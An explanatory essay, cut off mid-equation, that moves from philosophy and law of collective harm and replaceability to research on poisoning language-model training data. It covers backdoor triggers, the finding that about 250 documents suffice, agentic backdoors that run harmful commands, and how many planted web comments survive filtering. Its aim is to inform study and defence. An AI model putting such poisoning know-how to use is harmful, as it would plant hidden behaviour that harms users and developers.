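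Other people may also change their behaviour in response to mine. Venkatesh gives the example of a cap-and-trade scheme, in which companies must buy permits for their carbon emissions from a limited supply. If I buy fewer carbon-intensive goods, my suppliers need fewer permits, so other companies can buy those permits and emit the carbon instead. The probability $p$ must therefore be the chance that the total would still fall one short after everyone else had reacted to my choice.

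## When several causes would each be enough

"It would happen anyway" can be true because others are already doing enough, or because someone else would step in. In the village, the wall needed 95 sandbags and got 100, so any one villager could have stayed at home without letting the water in. When a chemist joins a weapons programme because somebody else would take the job, the work would stop if the post stayed empty. It would go on without this chemist only because the employer would find another.

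The village wall is a case of *overdetermination*, meaning that more causes are present than the outcome needs, so removing any one of them does not change the outcome. The chemist's excuse rests on *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would make the same contribution if the chemist did not. We can tell them apart by imagining that one person's act is removed while everyone else carries on as before. If the outcome still happens, it was overdetermined. If it happens only after other people have had time to react, the person was replaceable. If 95 villagers had carried bags while one more waited on the bank in case someone dropped out, each of the 95 would have been replaceable, but the wall would still have needed every bag.

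Anyone who wants to change the outcome needs to know whether it is overdetermined or whether people who leave would be replaced. Six villagers could have brought down the overdetermined wall by all staying at home. But six chemists who resign together may achieve nothing if plenty of applicants can replace them. Abolishing their posts would end the work.

### How replaceable?

Venkatesh, who calls replaceability "pre-emption", discusses George, a chemist invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who is offered a job in weapons research and hears that another scientist will do the work if he refuses. Venkatesh points out that appealing to thresholds and small chances doesn't support the case against taking the job. Filling the post makes a large difference, but if someone is certain to fill it, George's acceptance doesn't raise the probability that it is filled, so its expected effect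 is zero.

Real replacements are rarely certain or exact. If my act does harm $H$, the chance that somebody replaces me is $r$, and the replacement would do harm $H'$, then the expected effect of my taking part is

$$H - rH'.$$

Suppose George's research would lead to 200 deaths. If there is a 95% chance that an equally good chemist would replace him, his taking the job causes ten deaths in expectation, so the likely replacement hardly excuses him. If a keener chemist would certainly replace him and cause 220 deaths, George saves 20 people by taking the job and working slowly. Venkatesh notes that the chance of an empty post and the chance of a more dangerous successor might roughly cancel out.

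Replacement can also be partial. If I burn less fuel, some of what I save may stay in the ground and somebody else may burn the rest, so Venkatesh expects a one-tonne cut in my emissions to reduce the world's by less than a tonne. John Broome has put the expected harm of a drive in an SUV at about a dollar. If other people's extra emissions offset 40% of any cut, the expected harm would be about 60 cents.

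Markets produce replacements without anybody intending it. In Iris Marion Young's account of the clothing industry, which Venkatesh takes up, a factory owner who pays for safer conditions loses orders to a rival with worse conditions, and a brand that pays its suppliers more loses customers to a cheaper brand. The owner and the brand can each truthfully say that the workers would suffer anyway. AI companies use the same argument when they point to what competitors have already released.

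### Who belongs to the group?

Parfit claims in *Reasons and Persons* that the two simultaneous shooters act wrongly as members of a group, so he needs a rule for who belongs to the group. The victim would have lived if both shooters and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is not one of the killers. Parfit therefore defines the group as the smallest set of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which includes the two shooters but not Astaire.

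The rule also gives a sensible result in a harder case. X tricks someone into drinking a poison that will kill painfully within minutes. Y then saves another person's life in the only way possible, which also kills the poisoned victim at once. The victim would have lived if X alone had acted differently, so under the rule X is the whole "group" and Y has done nothing wrong.

Looking for the single smallest group whose absence would have changed the outcome fails when there are spare contributors. Suppose five people stand on a platform that needs four to lift the trapped miners. The miners would have died if any two of the five had stayed away, so all ten possible pairs tie for the smallest group. At the village wall, any six of the hundred villagers would be a smallest group, and there are more than a billion such groups.

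Parfit deals with spare contributors by asking what each person had reason to believe. Someone who thinks a group is already large enough has no reason to join it. If a latecomer adds a pint to a water cart that others have already filled with a pint each, then each person's pint made no difference, because the other pints would have been enough. The earlier givers were still right to give, because they had no reason to expect a latecomer. The latecomer could see that the cart was full and so had no reason to add to it.

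Four years after the book, Parfit took back the appeal to groups altogether in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). He argued that the effects each person had reason to expect are enough to explain the wrong. If neither shooter knew about the other, each had every reason to think that their own shot would kill. If they planned it together, neither would have fired without the other's agreement, so each did wrong earlier, by agreeing and thereby making the other's shot likely. By the time they fire, each can truthfully say that the victim will die anyway, but each helped to make that true by agreeing to the plan.

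In the remaining case, the shooters have no agreement, but each is certain that the other will fire. Parfit gives no general verdict and says that blame may depend on their motives, such as wanting to shield each other from responsibility. In practice, people are seldom certain. If there is the slightest chance that enough others will hold back, and holding back has no drawbacks of its own, doing so can't make the outcome worse and might make it better.

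The draft also argues, more generally, that we can only say who belongs to a harmful group by leaving out people whose acts have no effect, which returns us to judging single acts. Budolfson observes in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* that loosening the rule to count any connection with wrongdoers would make almost every purchase wrong, because nearly everything in the shops depends on fuel from oil companies that routinely commit abuses.

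Christopher Kutz instead bases membership on intention, so that I take part in what a group does if I mean to do my part in a shared project. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, replies that if my pint of water is useless to the thirsty, it is hard to see how pouring it in counts as doing my part. If it counts because it expresses solidarity, I could express solidarity by holding up a banner and keep the water.

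### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016) offers an alternative in *Featured Philosop-her*. She suggests that many voters see casting a ballot as real progress towards electing their candidate, without expecting it to decide the result. She thinks they are right, and that it is a mistake to assume that an act must be useless if it makes no difference.

Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that I have a reason to act if my act could help, and sets out the conditions for this. My act must be capable of being part of what causes the outcome. When I act, it must also still be possible that the outcome will happen partly because enough people do the same, and possible that it will fail to happen partly because too few do.

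These conditions rule out causes that are plainly superfluous. In Asker's example, people on a ship that is taking on water bail it out with buckets, unaware that infallible pumps will start just in time. If they empty the ship first, each bucketful is part of what saved it, but none of them helped, because the ship was never going to sink. Likewise, a villager who adds a bag to a wall that is certain to hold could not be helping, but one who carries a bag at dusk, when nobody knows how many will come, could be, even if a hundred bags turn up.

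Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, objects that on Nefsky's view, whether you have a reason to help depends too much on who or what supplies the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 thirsty people and 10,000 pints of water, one of them yours. On Nefsky's view, you have a reason to add your pint if the other 9,999 belong to people who might add theirs. If those people are replaced with 9,999 machines, each exactly as likely to release its pint, your reason seems to vanish, although the water and the odds are the same. This is because machines don't perform acts, so the outcome can no longer fail through a lack of other people's acts. Nefsky could count anything that adds water, but then you would also have a reason to add your pint when one machine will release either all 9,999 pints or none, and adding it in that case seems pointless to Fanciullo.

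Another variation replaces the altruists with selfish people on a slippery floor, who may fall and accidentally spill their water into the cart. Spilling is arguably an act, so your reason to contribute would return. Fanciullo finds it odd that accidents should restore a reason that machines removed. He suspects that the relevant factor, if there is one, is whether the others *intend* to contribute. He admits that these are appeals to intuition and not a refutation.

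Asker raises a different objection, which starts from Nefsky's own view that the reason to help gets weaker when the act's causal contribution is small or the outcome is nearly settled. Nefsky criticises the appeal to expected effects because it sometimes yields only a feeble reason. But if a tiny chance of making a difference gives a feeble reason, a tiny chance of helping should too. Asker thinks the reason to help is feeble in large cases such as climate change, where regulation and technology may matter far more than individual choices.

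Asker's objection seems to me the more damaging, because it applies to the cases the theory was built for.

Nefsky's account still gives an answer when there is no sharp threshold. She agrees with Parfit that adding more is pointless if the outcome is already certain.

Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, offers another description, that a spare contribution brings an outcome closer or pushes it further away, even if the outcome stays the same. With 100 bags on the wall, six would have to go missing before the village flooded, but with 99, only five would. The village stays dry in both cases, but with 99 bags it has less protection against the next mishap.

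### How courts decide what caused a harm

Courts have to settle this question to decide who must pay for a harm. They usually start with the *but-for test*, under which an act counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. This is a test of the act's marginal effect. Suppose two people carelessly start fires on opposite sides of a house, and the fires merge and burn it down. If either fire would have been enough, each person can show that the house would have burned without theirs. Neither fire then counts as a cause under the test, although the two fires plainly destroyed the house.

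In a passage that Parfit quotes, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote that the test "must break down altogether" in such cases unless courts also consider which conditions were sufficient. Richard Wright developed their idea in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). On his test, an act is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS). The conditions in the set must all have been actually present, and together they must have been enough for the harm, but not enough without the act.

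In the house example, the first fire, the dry timber, the wind and the absence of firefighters are together enough to burn the house down, even without the second fire. The remaining conditions in that set are not enough without the first fire, so the first fire was a cause. By the same reasoning, so was the second. At the village wall, any bag together with 94 others is enough for the wall to hold, but those 94 alone are not, so all hundred bags helped cause the wall to hold.

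The test does not count would-be replacements as causes. If George takes the job, his research is a cause of the weapon, but the chemist who would have replaced him is not, because that chemist never did the work. Someone can therefore be a cause without having any marginal effect. George can't deny his part in the weapon by saying someone else would have taken the job, though he can still argue that refusing would have saved nobody.

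The test also doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. In one of Wright's examples, seven people each release one unit of pollution when five units are enough to do the damage, and all seven are causes. With a million polluters, each would still be a cause. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, excuses someone whose contribution to a sufficient set was only trivial. So a small share can limit someone's liability, after the court has settled what caused the harm.

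Asbestos cases add a problem of evidence. Several employers carelessly expose a worker to asbestos dust, and decades later the worker develops mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered such claims in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). More dust was known to mean more risk, but medicine could not show whether one fibre, a few or many had started the disease. One employer's dust might have caused it alone, or dust from several employers might have been more than enough. A court that doesn't know which of these happened can't use the NESS test to decide whether a particular employer's dust was a cause.

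A claimant normally has to prove that a defendant more probably than not caused the harm. If three employers were responsible for equal amounts of dust, the chance that any given one caused the cancer would be about a third, so all three would escape liability even though their dust together almost certainly caused it. The judges rejected that result and held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk.

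The courts then had to decide how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that each was liable only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within three months. A worker can now recover full damages from any responsible employer, who may seek contributions from the rest. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held an employer fully liable although its factory's dust had raised the worker's risk by only 18% above the background level. On that figure, the dust would account for about 15 in every 100 such cancers.

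English courts divide damages by exposure for asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that gets worse with each further dose of asbestos. The harm is closer to a sum of the effects of each exposure, so an employer's share of the dust gives some indication of its share of the harm.

These rules exist partly to be fair to sick workers and partly to give employers a reason to control dust, so they don't prove that each employer made a difference. But they do prevent careless employers from escaping liability by blaming one another.

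### When everyone accepts the same excuse

Parfit describes a lake where each fisherman catches more by fishing without limit, and lowers everyone else's catch by a trivial amount. They all conclude that such small effects don't count, and a few seasons later none of them can feed their families. Each considered only the effect of one boat, but they all acted on the same excuse, so its effect was the combined effect of all the boats.

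A buffer large enough to cover independent absences may fail in the same way if one argument persuades everyone to stay at home. Suppose each of the hundred villagers has a 1% chance of staying at home, independently of the others. On average one stays away, and the chance that six or more do, which would flood the village, is about 1 in 1,900. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that a neighbour convinces everyone that a single bag doesn't matter, and they all stay at home. The average number of absentees is still one, but the chance of a flood rises to 1 in 100.

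The persuasive neighbour can't claim to have withheld only one bag, because their marginal effect is the combined effect of all the acts they bring about. The same is true of someone who writes a rule that thousands of people will follow, or a company that decides how every copy of a program will behave.

It is harder to say what to do when I influence nobody but expect others to reason as I do. David Lewis gave a clean version in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). Two people sit in separate rooms, and each may take $1,000 or decline it. Each also receives $1 million if the *other* declines. Suppose the other person is an exact copy of you, facing exactly the same situation. Your winnings are:

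| | Your copy declines | Your copy takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| You decline | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Causal decision theory*, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out in 1978, ranks acts by what they would cause. You cannot affect what happens in the other room. If $c$ is the probability that your copy declines, declining is worth $1{,}000{,}000c$ dollars to you and taking the money is worth $1{,}000{,}000c + 1{,}000$. Taking it is $1,000 better whatever $c$ is, so the theory recommends taking it. Your copy does the same, and you each leave with $1,000 instead of a million.

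*Evidential decision theory*, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), ranks acts by how good an outcome you should expect if you learned you had performed them. If you decline, your copy has almost certainly declined too. Let $q$ be the probability that the two choices match. The expected payoff is $1{,}000{,}000q$ for declining and $1{,}000{,}000(1-q) + 1{,}000$ for taking the money, so declining is better whenever $q$ is above 0.5005. The same reasoning applies to anyone whose choice is slightly more likely than a coin toss to match yours.

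Lewis sided with causal decision theory and would have taken the thousand. Defenders of that theory say that declining only gives you good news about the other room and does not cause what happens there. Their opponents answer that pairs of copies who decline each leave with a thousand times as much money as pairs who take the thousand. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, which directly affects the excuse "The others will do it whatever I do." Anyone who offers that excuse is treating the others' choices as fixed. Under evidential decision theory, my accepting it is evidence that people like me are accepting it too.

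Ordinary people, however, are poor copies of one another. In 1983 the writer Douglas Hofstadter invited twenty friends to play a similar game by post, in which each made a single choice that was played against everyone else's. He hoped they would see that they all faced the same problem, expect to reach the same answer, and so cooperate. If all of them had, each would have earned $57. Six cooperated and earned $15 each, while the other fourteen earned $43 each. Copies of one computer program given identical inputs fit Lewis's example much better than Hofstadter's friends did.

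### When it really would happen anyway

Sometimes "my contribution barely matters" is a good reason not to contribute. Parfit imagines that I can save either J's life or K's arm. I know that someone else will save J if I don't, and that nobody else can help K. I should save K's arm. If I saved J because I counted J's life as my achievement, K would lose an arm and J would be no better off.

The example works because the replacement is certain and would do the job just as well. The higher the stakes, the closer to certain the replacement must be. Suppose I would lose $c$ by refusing, and there is a probability $r$ that someone else would take my place and do the same harm $H$. The excuse then holds only when $(1-r)H$ is smaller than $c$. For George, with 200 lives at stake, refusing would still prevent two deaths in expectation even if the chance of replacement were 99%. An employer's assurance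 that "someone else will do it" is weak evidence for a figure that high, particularly if the job has been hard to fill. The excuse is also weaker if the successor would start a year later or do the work badly, because the harm would then be later or smaller.

The replacement must also be ready for reasons that have nothing to do with me. Parfit's conspirators fail this condition because each got the other to shoot by agreeing to shoot too. So does a chemist who trains a deputy and then argues that resigning would be futile because the deputy would take over. Two rivals may each carry on only because the other does, and each can then truthfully say that the other isn't stopping. But if one stopped first, the other might stop too, so a laboratory considering slowing down has to estimate how its rival would react before it can use the rival as an excuse to continue.

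## Poisoned training data and why a fixed number of documents can suffice

Language model developers take much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Data poisoning* means placing harmful examples in that data to change how a model behaves. The attacker often wants to create a *backdoor*, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the *trigger*, is present. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

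A developer might reason that a few hundred bad documents among hundreds of millions can't do much. Until 2025, most researchers studying data poisoning assumed an attacker would need far more.

### The percentage assumption

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which software first splits into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). In *post-training*, developers then teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

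Souly, Rando and colleagues write in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues showed that poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough to create several kinds of backdoor. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so they couldn't tell whether a larger dataset would need more poisoned text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had argued in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set. An attacker who needed 0.1% therefore seemed to have a realistic chance.

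But a fixed percentage means more documents as the dataset grows. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens for each of its *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. By that rule, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the attacker would need about 9 million such documents. If the percentage determines whether an attack succeeds, models become harder to poison as they grow.

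This reasoning relies on *dilution*, meaning that an input's effect weakens as other inputs are added. Inputs to an average are diluted this way, but the documents that create a backdoor may not be.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

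The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of ordinary text with and without the trigger, then compared the *perplexity* of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was about as hard to guess as one drawn from 20 equally likely options, and gibberish scores much higher. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text had noticeably degraded and the attack had worked.

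With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size. The table shows how small a share of the training data those documents were and how many the attacker would have needed under the percentage assumption.

| Parameters | Training tokens (about) | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
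| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

A hundred poisoned documents did not work at any model size. Charts in Anthropic's own account of the study suggest why. In the two largest models, text generated after the trigger began to lose coherence only after the models had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then it deteriorated quickly. This looks like a threshold in the number of poisoned documents, and a single attacker who plants all 250 crosses it.

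The models trained on half or twice the usual amount of text help to rule out the possibility that the constant count is a coincidence. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so their extra parameters might make up for the extra clean text diluting the poison. But these models stayed the same size while the clean data varied fourfold, and the backdoor still took hold after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

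The team found the same pattern with another behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. For this they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share. It also made little difference how much clean text the model had read beforehand. The researchers poisoned one copy about a quarter of the way through its original training, one halfway and one almost at the end, and about four batches of poisoned text gave each of them a strong backdoor. (A batch is the group of examples that the software processes before each adjustment of the parameters.)

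Poisoning barely changed the Pythia model's ordinary abilities. The poisoned model's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's. Meta's expert witness used this kind of measurement to argue that a single book was worth almost nothing. Benchmarks average over many ordinary questions, so they can show that an input has little effect on ordinary answers, but they would not detect a large effect on the few prompts that contain a trigger.

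### A hundred times more clean data, four more poisoned examples

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model by training it further on a much smaller and more selective dataset. Souly and colleagues poisoned this stage too. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on some examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests and others that taught it to comply with them if the trigger was present. They mixed these with harmless examples and varied the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset.

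They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

For the Llama experiments, the team fitted a formula for the success rate $S$, given $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$:

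$$S = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

According to the formula, a success rate of 80% requires about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. So dilution has some effect, but a hundredfold increase in the data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about four. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit their results about as well, so this one may be unreliable for much larger datasets. For the Pythia experiments, the formula they found didn't include the size of the dataset.

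### Clean documents that never mention the trigger

A simple spam filter might give every word a weight and add up the weights of the words in an email. Suppose someone slips 250 spam emails into its training data, all marked as harmless and all containing the made-up word "florbit". The filter can fit these examples by learning that "florbit" is a strong sign of a harmless email. Training on another million genuine emails will improve the weights for words like "invoice" and "lottery", but none of those emails contains "florbit", so they provide no evidence for changing its weight.

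Now suppose the word is "meeting", which appears in 1% of genuine emails. With a million genuine emails, 10,000 contain the word, and the poisoned emails make up about 2.4% of all emails containing it. With ten million, that share falls to about 0.25%. Dilution works in this case because the filter keeps learning from genuine emails what "meeting" normally indicates.

In general, if $k$ poisoned documents contain the cue and $c$ clean ones do too, the share that matters most is

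$$\frac{k}{k+c}.$$

When $c$ is zero, this is 100%, no matter how large the rest of the dataset is. The 250 poisoned documents in the largest model's training data were only 0.00016% of the tokens, but if the trigger appeared nowhere else, they were the model's only evidence about what should follow it. Dividing by all the tokens includes a vast amount of text that is irrelevant to what should follow the trigger.

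This doesn't explain why the attack needed 250 documents when a single one would also have been 100% of the evidence. Each training step changes the parameters only slightly, so an association usually has to appear repeatedly in the training data before it shows in the model's behaviour. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack's success depends on how many separate steps include poison, because the model needed more poisoned examples when many arrived in the same batch.

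Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, had already proved a result of this kind for systems that sort inputs into two classes. They assume that ordinary data leave some features unused and that the trigger uses one of them. A backdoor then succeeds if the number of poisoned examples is at least some constant times

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the rules the system can learn, $\varepsilon$ is how often the backdoor may fail on triggered inputs, and $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The amount of clean data does not appear in this expression, so the poisoned examples can be a vanishing fraction of the total.

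The result requires the system to have what Manoj and Blum call *memorization capacity*, the ability to give arbitrary answers on inputs that never appear in ordinary data while still answering ordinary inputs correctly. If this capacity is zero, no backdoor of this kind is possible. For example, a spam filter that ignores every word absent from genuine emails has no weight for "florbit" and can't learn the association. A language model has billions of parameters and can read almost any string of characters, so its capacity is probably large.

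*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) finds that a backdoor attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, the trigger, and how the clean data are distributed. Where clean examples are sparse, a smaller change to the input can serve as a trigger. This supports the explanation that poisoning works because the clean data contain little that contradicts it, although the poisoned share still matters in the paper's theory.

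Training on clean text without the trigger can weaken or strengthen a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean data alone, the German backdoor slowly faded. A likely reason is that the model uses many of the same parameters for triggered and ordinary text, so training on ordinary text gradually disturbs what it learned from triggered text. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean examples can also strengthen a backdoor, though a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary.

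The percentage of poisoned data is still a sensible measure for other kinds of damage. Nearly every clean document helps a model predict ordinary text, so *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how the loss of general quality depends on the poisoned share.

### Harder behaviours and later training

Anthropic describes the backdoors in the 2025 study as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's frontier models. The usual training set grew about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, reaching 260 billion tokens. A training set of 15 trillion tokens would be almost sixty times as large as that.

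The number 250 is not universal. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to take a hidden harmful action, and found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no attack worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data.

Small numbers of poisoned documents look less alarming in pretraining experiments with more complex behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that made *agents*, models that can run commands on a user's computer, run a harmful command. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, trained models of three sizes on it, and then post-trained each on clean data. They gave the finished agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least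 one attempt included the command.

The backdoor survived, and with one kind of trigger it succeeded on 13% of prompts in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 52% in the 1.7-billion model and 93% in the 4-billion model. With another kind, the rate for the largest model was about 10%. The team then reduced the amount of poison for this weaker trigger, training one model at each level. At 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts.

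So ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiments produced a much weaker effect. But we can't tell from the results whether the percentage of poisoned documents or their number was responsible, because Hu and colleagues kept the dataset at 100 billion tokens throughout and so lowered both by the same factor. Putting the same 2,500 documents into a trillion tokens would help to separate the two. Even a backdoor that works 1.4% of the time could give an attacker control of some computers if thousands of people use the agent.

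Studies disagree on whether backdoors survive later training. Souly and colleagues tried to remove their German backdoor with examples of German questions answered in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 of these greatly weakened it, and for Pythia, 2,000 brought its success rate almost to zero. This fits the explanation that a few poisoned documents can suffice because the rest of the training data doesn't contradict them. Thousands of English examples in the original fine-tuning data did little to stop the model from learning the backdoor, but a hundred that addressed the unwanted behaviour greatly weakened it. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, while developers who don't know what an attacker has planted have to guess.

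### Does planted text reach the training data?

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data. A real attacker has to publish text on the web and hope that it gets in, and developers discard most of what they collect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how much text planted in comments on public web pages would survive. They replaced existing comments in a stored copy of the web, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the public filters behind Dolma 3, a recent training set.

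| Step | Proportion that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the check for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so someone who tried to plant text on 1,000 randomly chosen pages could expect one or two of them to end up in the training data. That is far below 100 documents, which were too few to poison any model that Souly and colleagues trained. The argument from smallness therefore holds for a casual attacker, but because of the filters. The size of the training set adds little protection, and a larger one gives attackers more pages to target.

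At the same rate, however, a determined attacker would need about 190,000 attempts on average to get 250 documents through, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

Automatically placed advertisements are a less promising route. Their text did not get through, because it is missing from the plain text that developers extract from web pages. Some developers also have a model rewrite documents before training. In the team's tests, rewriting removed the gibberish type of poison, so the main attack in the 2025 study would probably fail against a developer who rewrites all the data. About two-thirds of planted opinions remained after rewriting.

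Graf and colleagues also tested whether such opinions influence a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included comments in favour of one of two rival companies. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They reported the poison as a share of tokens, but they trained larger models on more text, so readers can compare models that saw similar amounts of poison at very different shares.

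| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens (about) | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Although the share differs tenfold within each pair, the shift is nearly the same. This is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out that the larger model learned more from each comment.

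Most of the shift disappeared when the team trained the models to follow instructions. At a 0.1% share, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest about 14%. Larger models lost more of the poison's effect here, whereas in the agent experiments the backdoor was strongest in the largest model. Perhaps training on ordinary instruction data weakens a general preference between companies but not the response to a rare trigger, though neither study tested this.

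The 0.13% estimate could be too high or too low for a particular developer. It comes from a simulation with one set of filters, and developers may collect and filter their data differently. Some websites also block automated comments in ways that a stored copy doesn't show.

Even an imperfect filter can defeat an attack that is close to the threshold. If a filter had caught 150 of the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments, the remaining 100 would have been too few. To leave only 100 out of 10,000 documents, it would have to catch 99% of them. The average share of poisoned documents that survive filtering can also mislead, because documents that teach the same association have to resemble one another, and a single rule may therefore catch all of them or none. As Anthropic points out, developers have the advantage of moving second, since they can search the data and test the trained model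 after the attacker has chosen what to plant.

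## When clean data weakens a bad input and when it strengthens it

Besides creating backdoors, bad documents can make a model slightly worse at everything. For this kind of damage, the argument that a small contribution barely matters is strong. In the simplest theory, a tenth as much bad data does a hundredth of the damage.

### Why a little poison barely lowers general quality

Halder and colleagues compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same design trained on the same number of tokens, and measured how much higher the poisoned model's perplexity was on clean text. Let $e$ be the poisoned share of the training tokens and $\Delta$ the relative increase in perplexity, so $\Delta = 0.01$ means perplexity is 1% higher.

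They prove that $\Delta$ grows as $e^2$ when $e$ is small, under two main conditions. The quantity that training minimises must vary smoothly with $e$, and training on clean data must end at an optimum where any small change to the parameters makes the model worse. A model with a single parameter $\theta$ is enough to show the proof's two steps.

Let $L(\theta)$ be the model's average error on clean text and $M(\theta)$ its average error on poisoned text. Training on the mixture minimises

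$$(1-e)\,L(\theta) + e\,M(\theta).$$

Let $\theta_0$ be the best value for clean text, where the slope of $L$ is zero. Near that point, the slope of $L$ is about $h(\theta-\theta_0)$, where $h$ measures how sharply $L$ curves, and the slope of $M$ is about some constant $g$. At the new optimum the two slopes cancel, so for small $e$

$$h(\theta-\theta_0) + e\,g \approx 0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \theta-\theta_0 \approx -\frac{g}{h}\,e.$$

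The parameter therefore moves in proportion to the poisoned share. The other step is to ask how much this movement costs on clean text. Since $L$ is flat at its minimum, the cost depends on the square of the distance moved:

$$L(\theta)-L(\theta_0) \approx \frac{h}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^2 \approx \frac{g^2}{2h}\,e^2.$$

Walking one metre from the lowest point of a smooth valley involves hardly any climb, and walking two metres involves four times as much, because height there rises with the square of distance. For small changes, the relative increase in perplexity is about the same as the increase in $L$, so $\Delta$ also rises with the square of the poison's share. If the constant $g^2/2h$ equals 1, then 1% poison raises perplexity by 0.01%, and 0.1% poison raises it by 0.0001%, so adding enough clean data to cut the share tenfold cuts the damage a hundredfold.

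The constant can be large, though. The number $g$ is how strongly the poisoned text pulls on the parameter, and it is fixed in the proof. If an attacker could make $g$ arbitrarily large, even a tiny share of poisoned text could have a large effect, just as a single error can move a mean by any amount if its size is unlimited. The constant is also large when $h$ is small, which happens when the clean text hardly determines the parameter.

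### Real training runs don't follow the square

Halder and colleagues trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text. The poison was short chats in which the user's message contained an unusual character repeated ten times as a trigger, and the reply was either random characters or French. They used larger shares of poison than most backdoor studies because they wanted to measure overall quality.

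The damage roughly followed a power law,

$$\Delta \approx C e^a,$$

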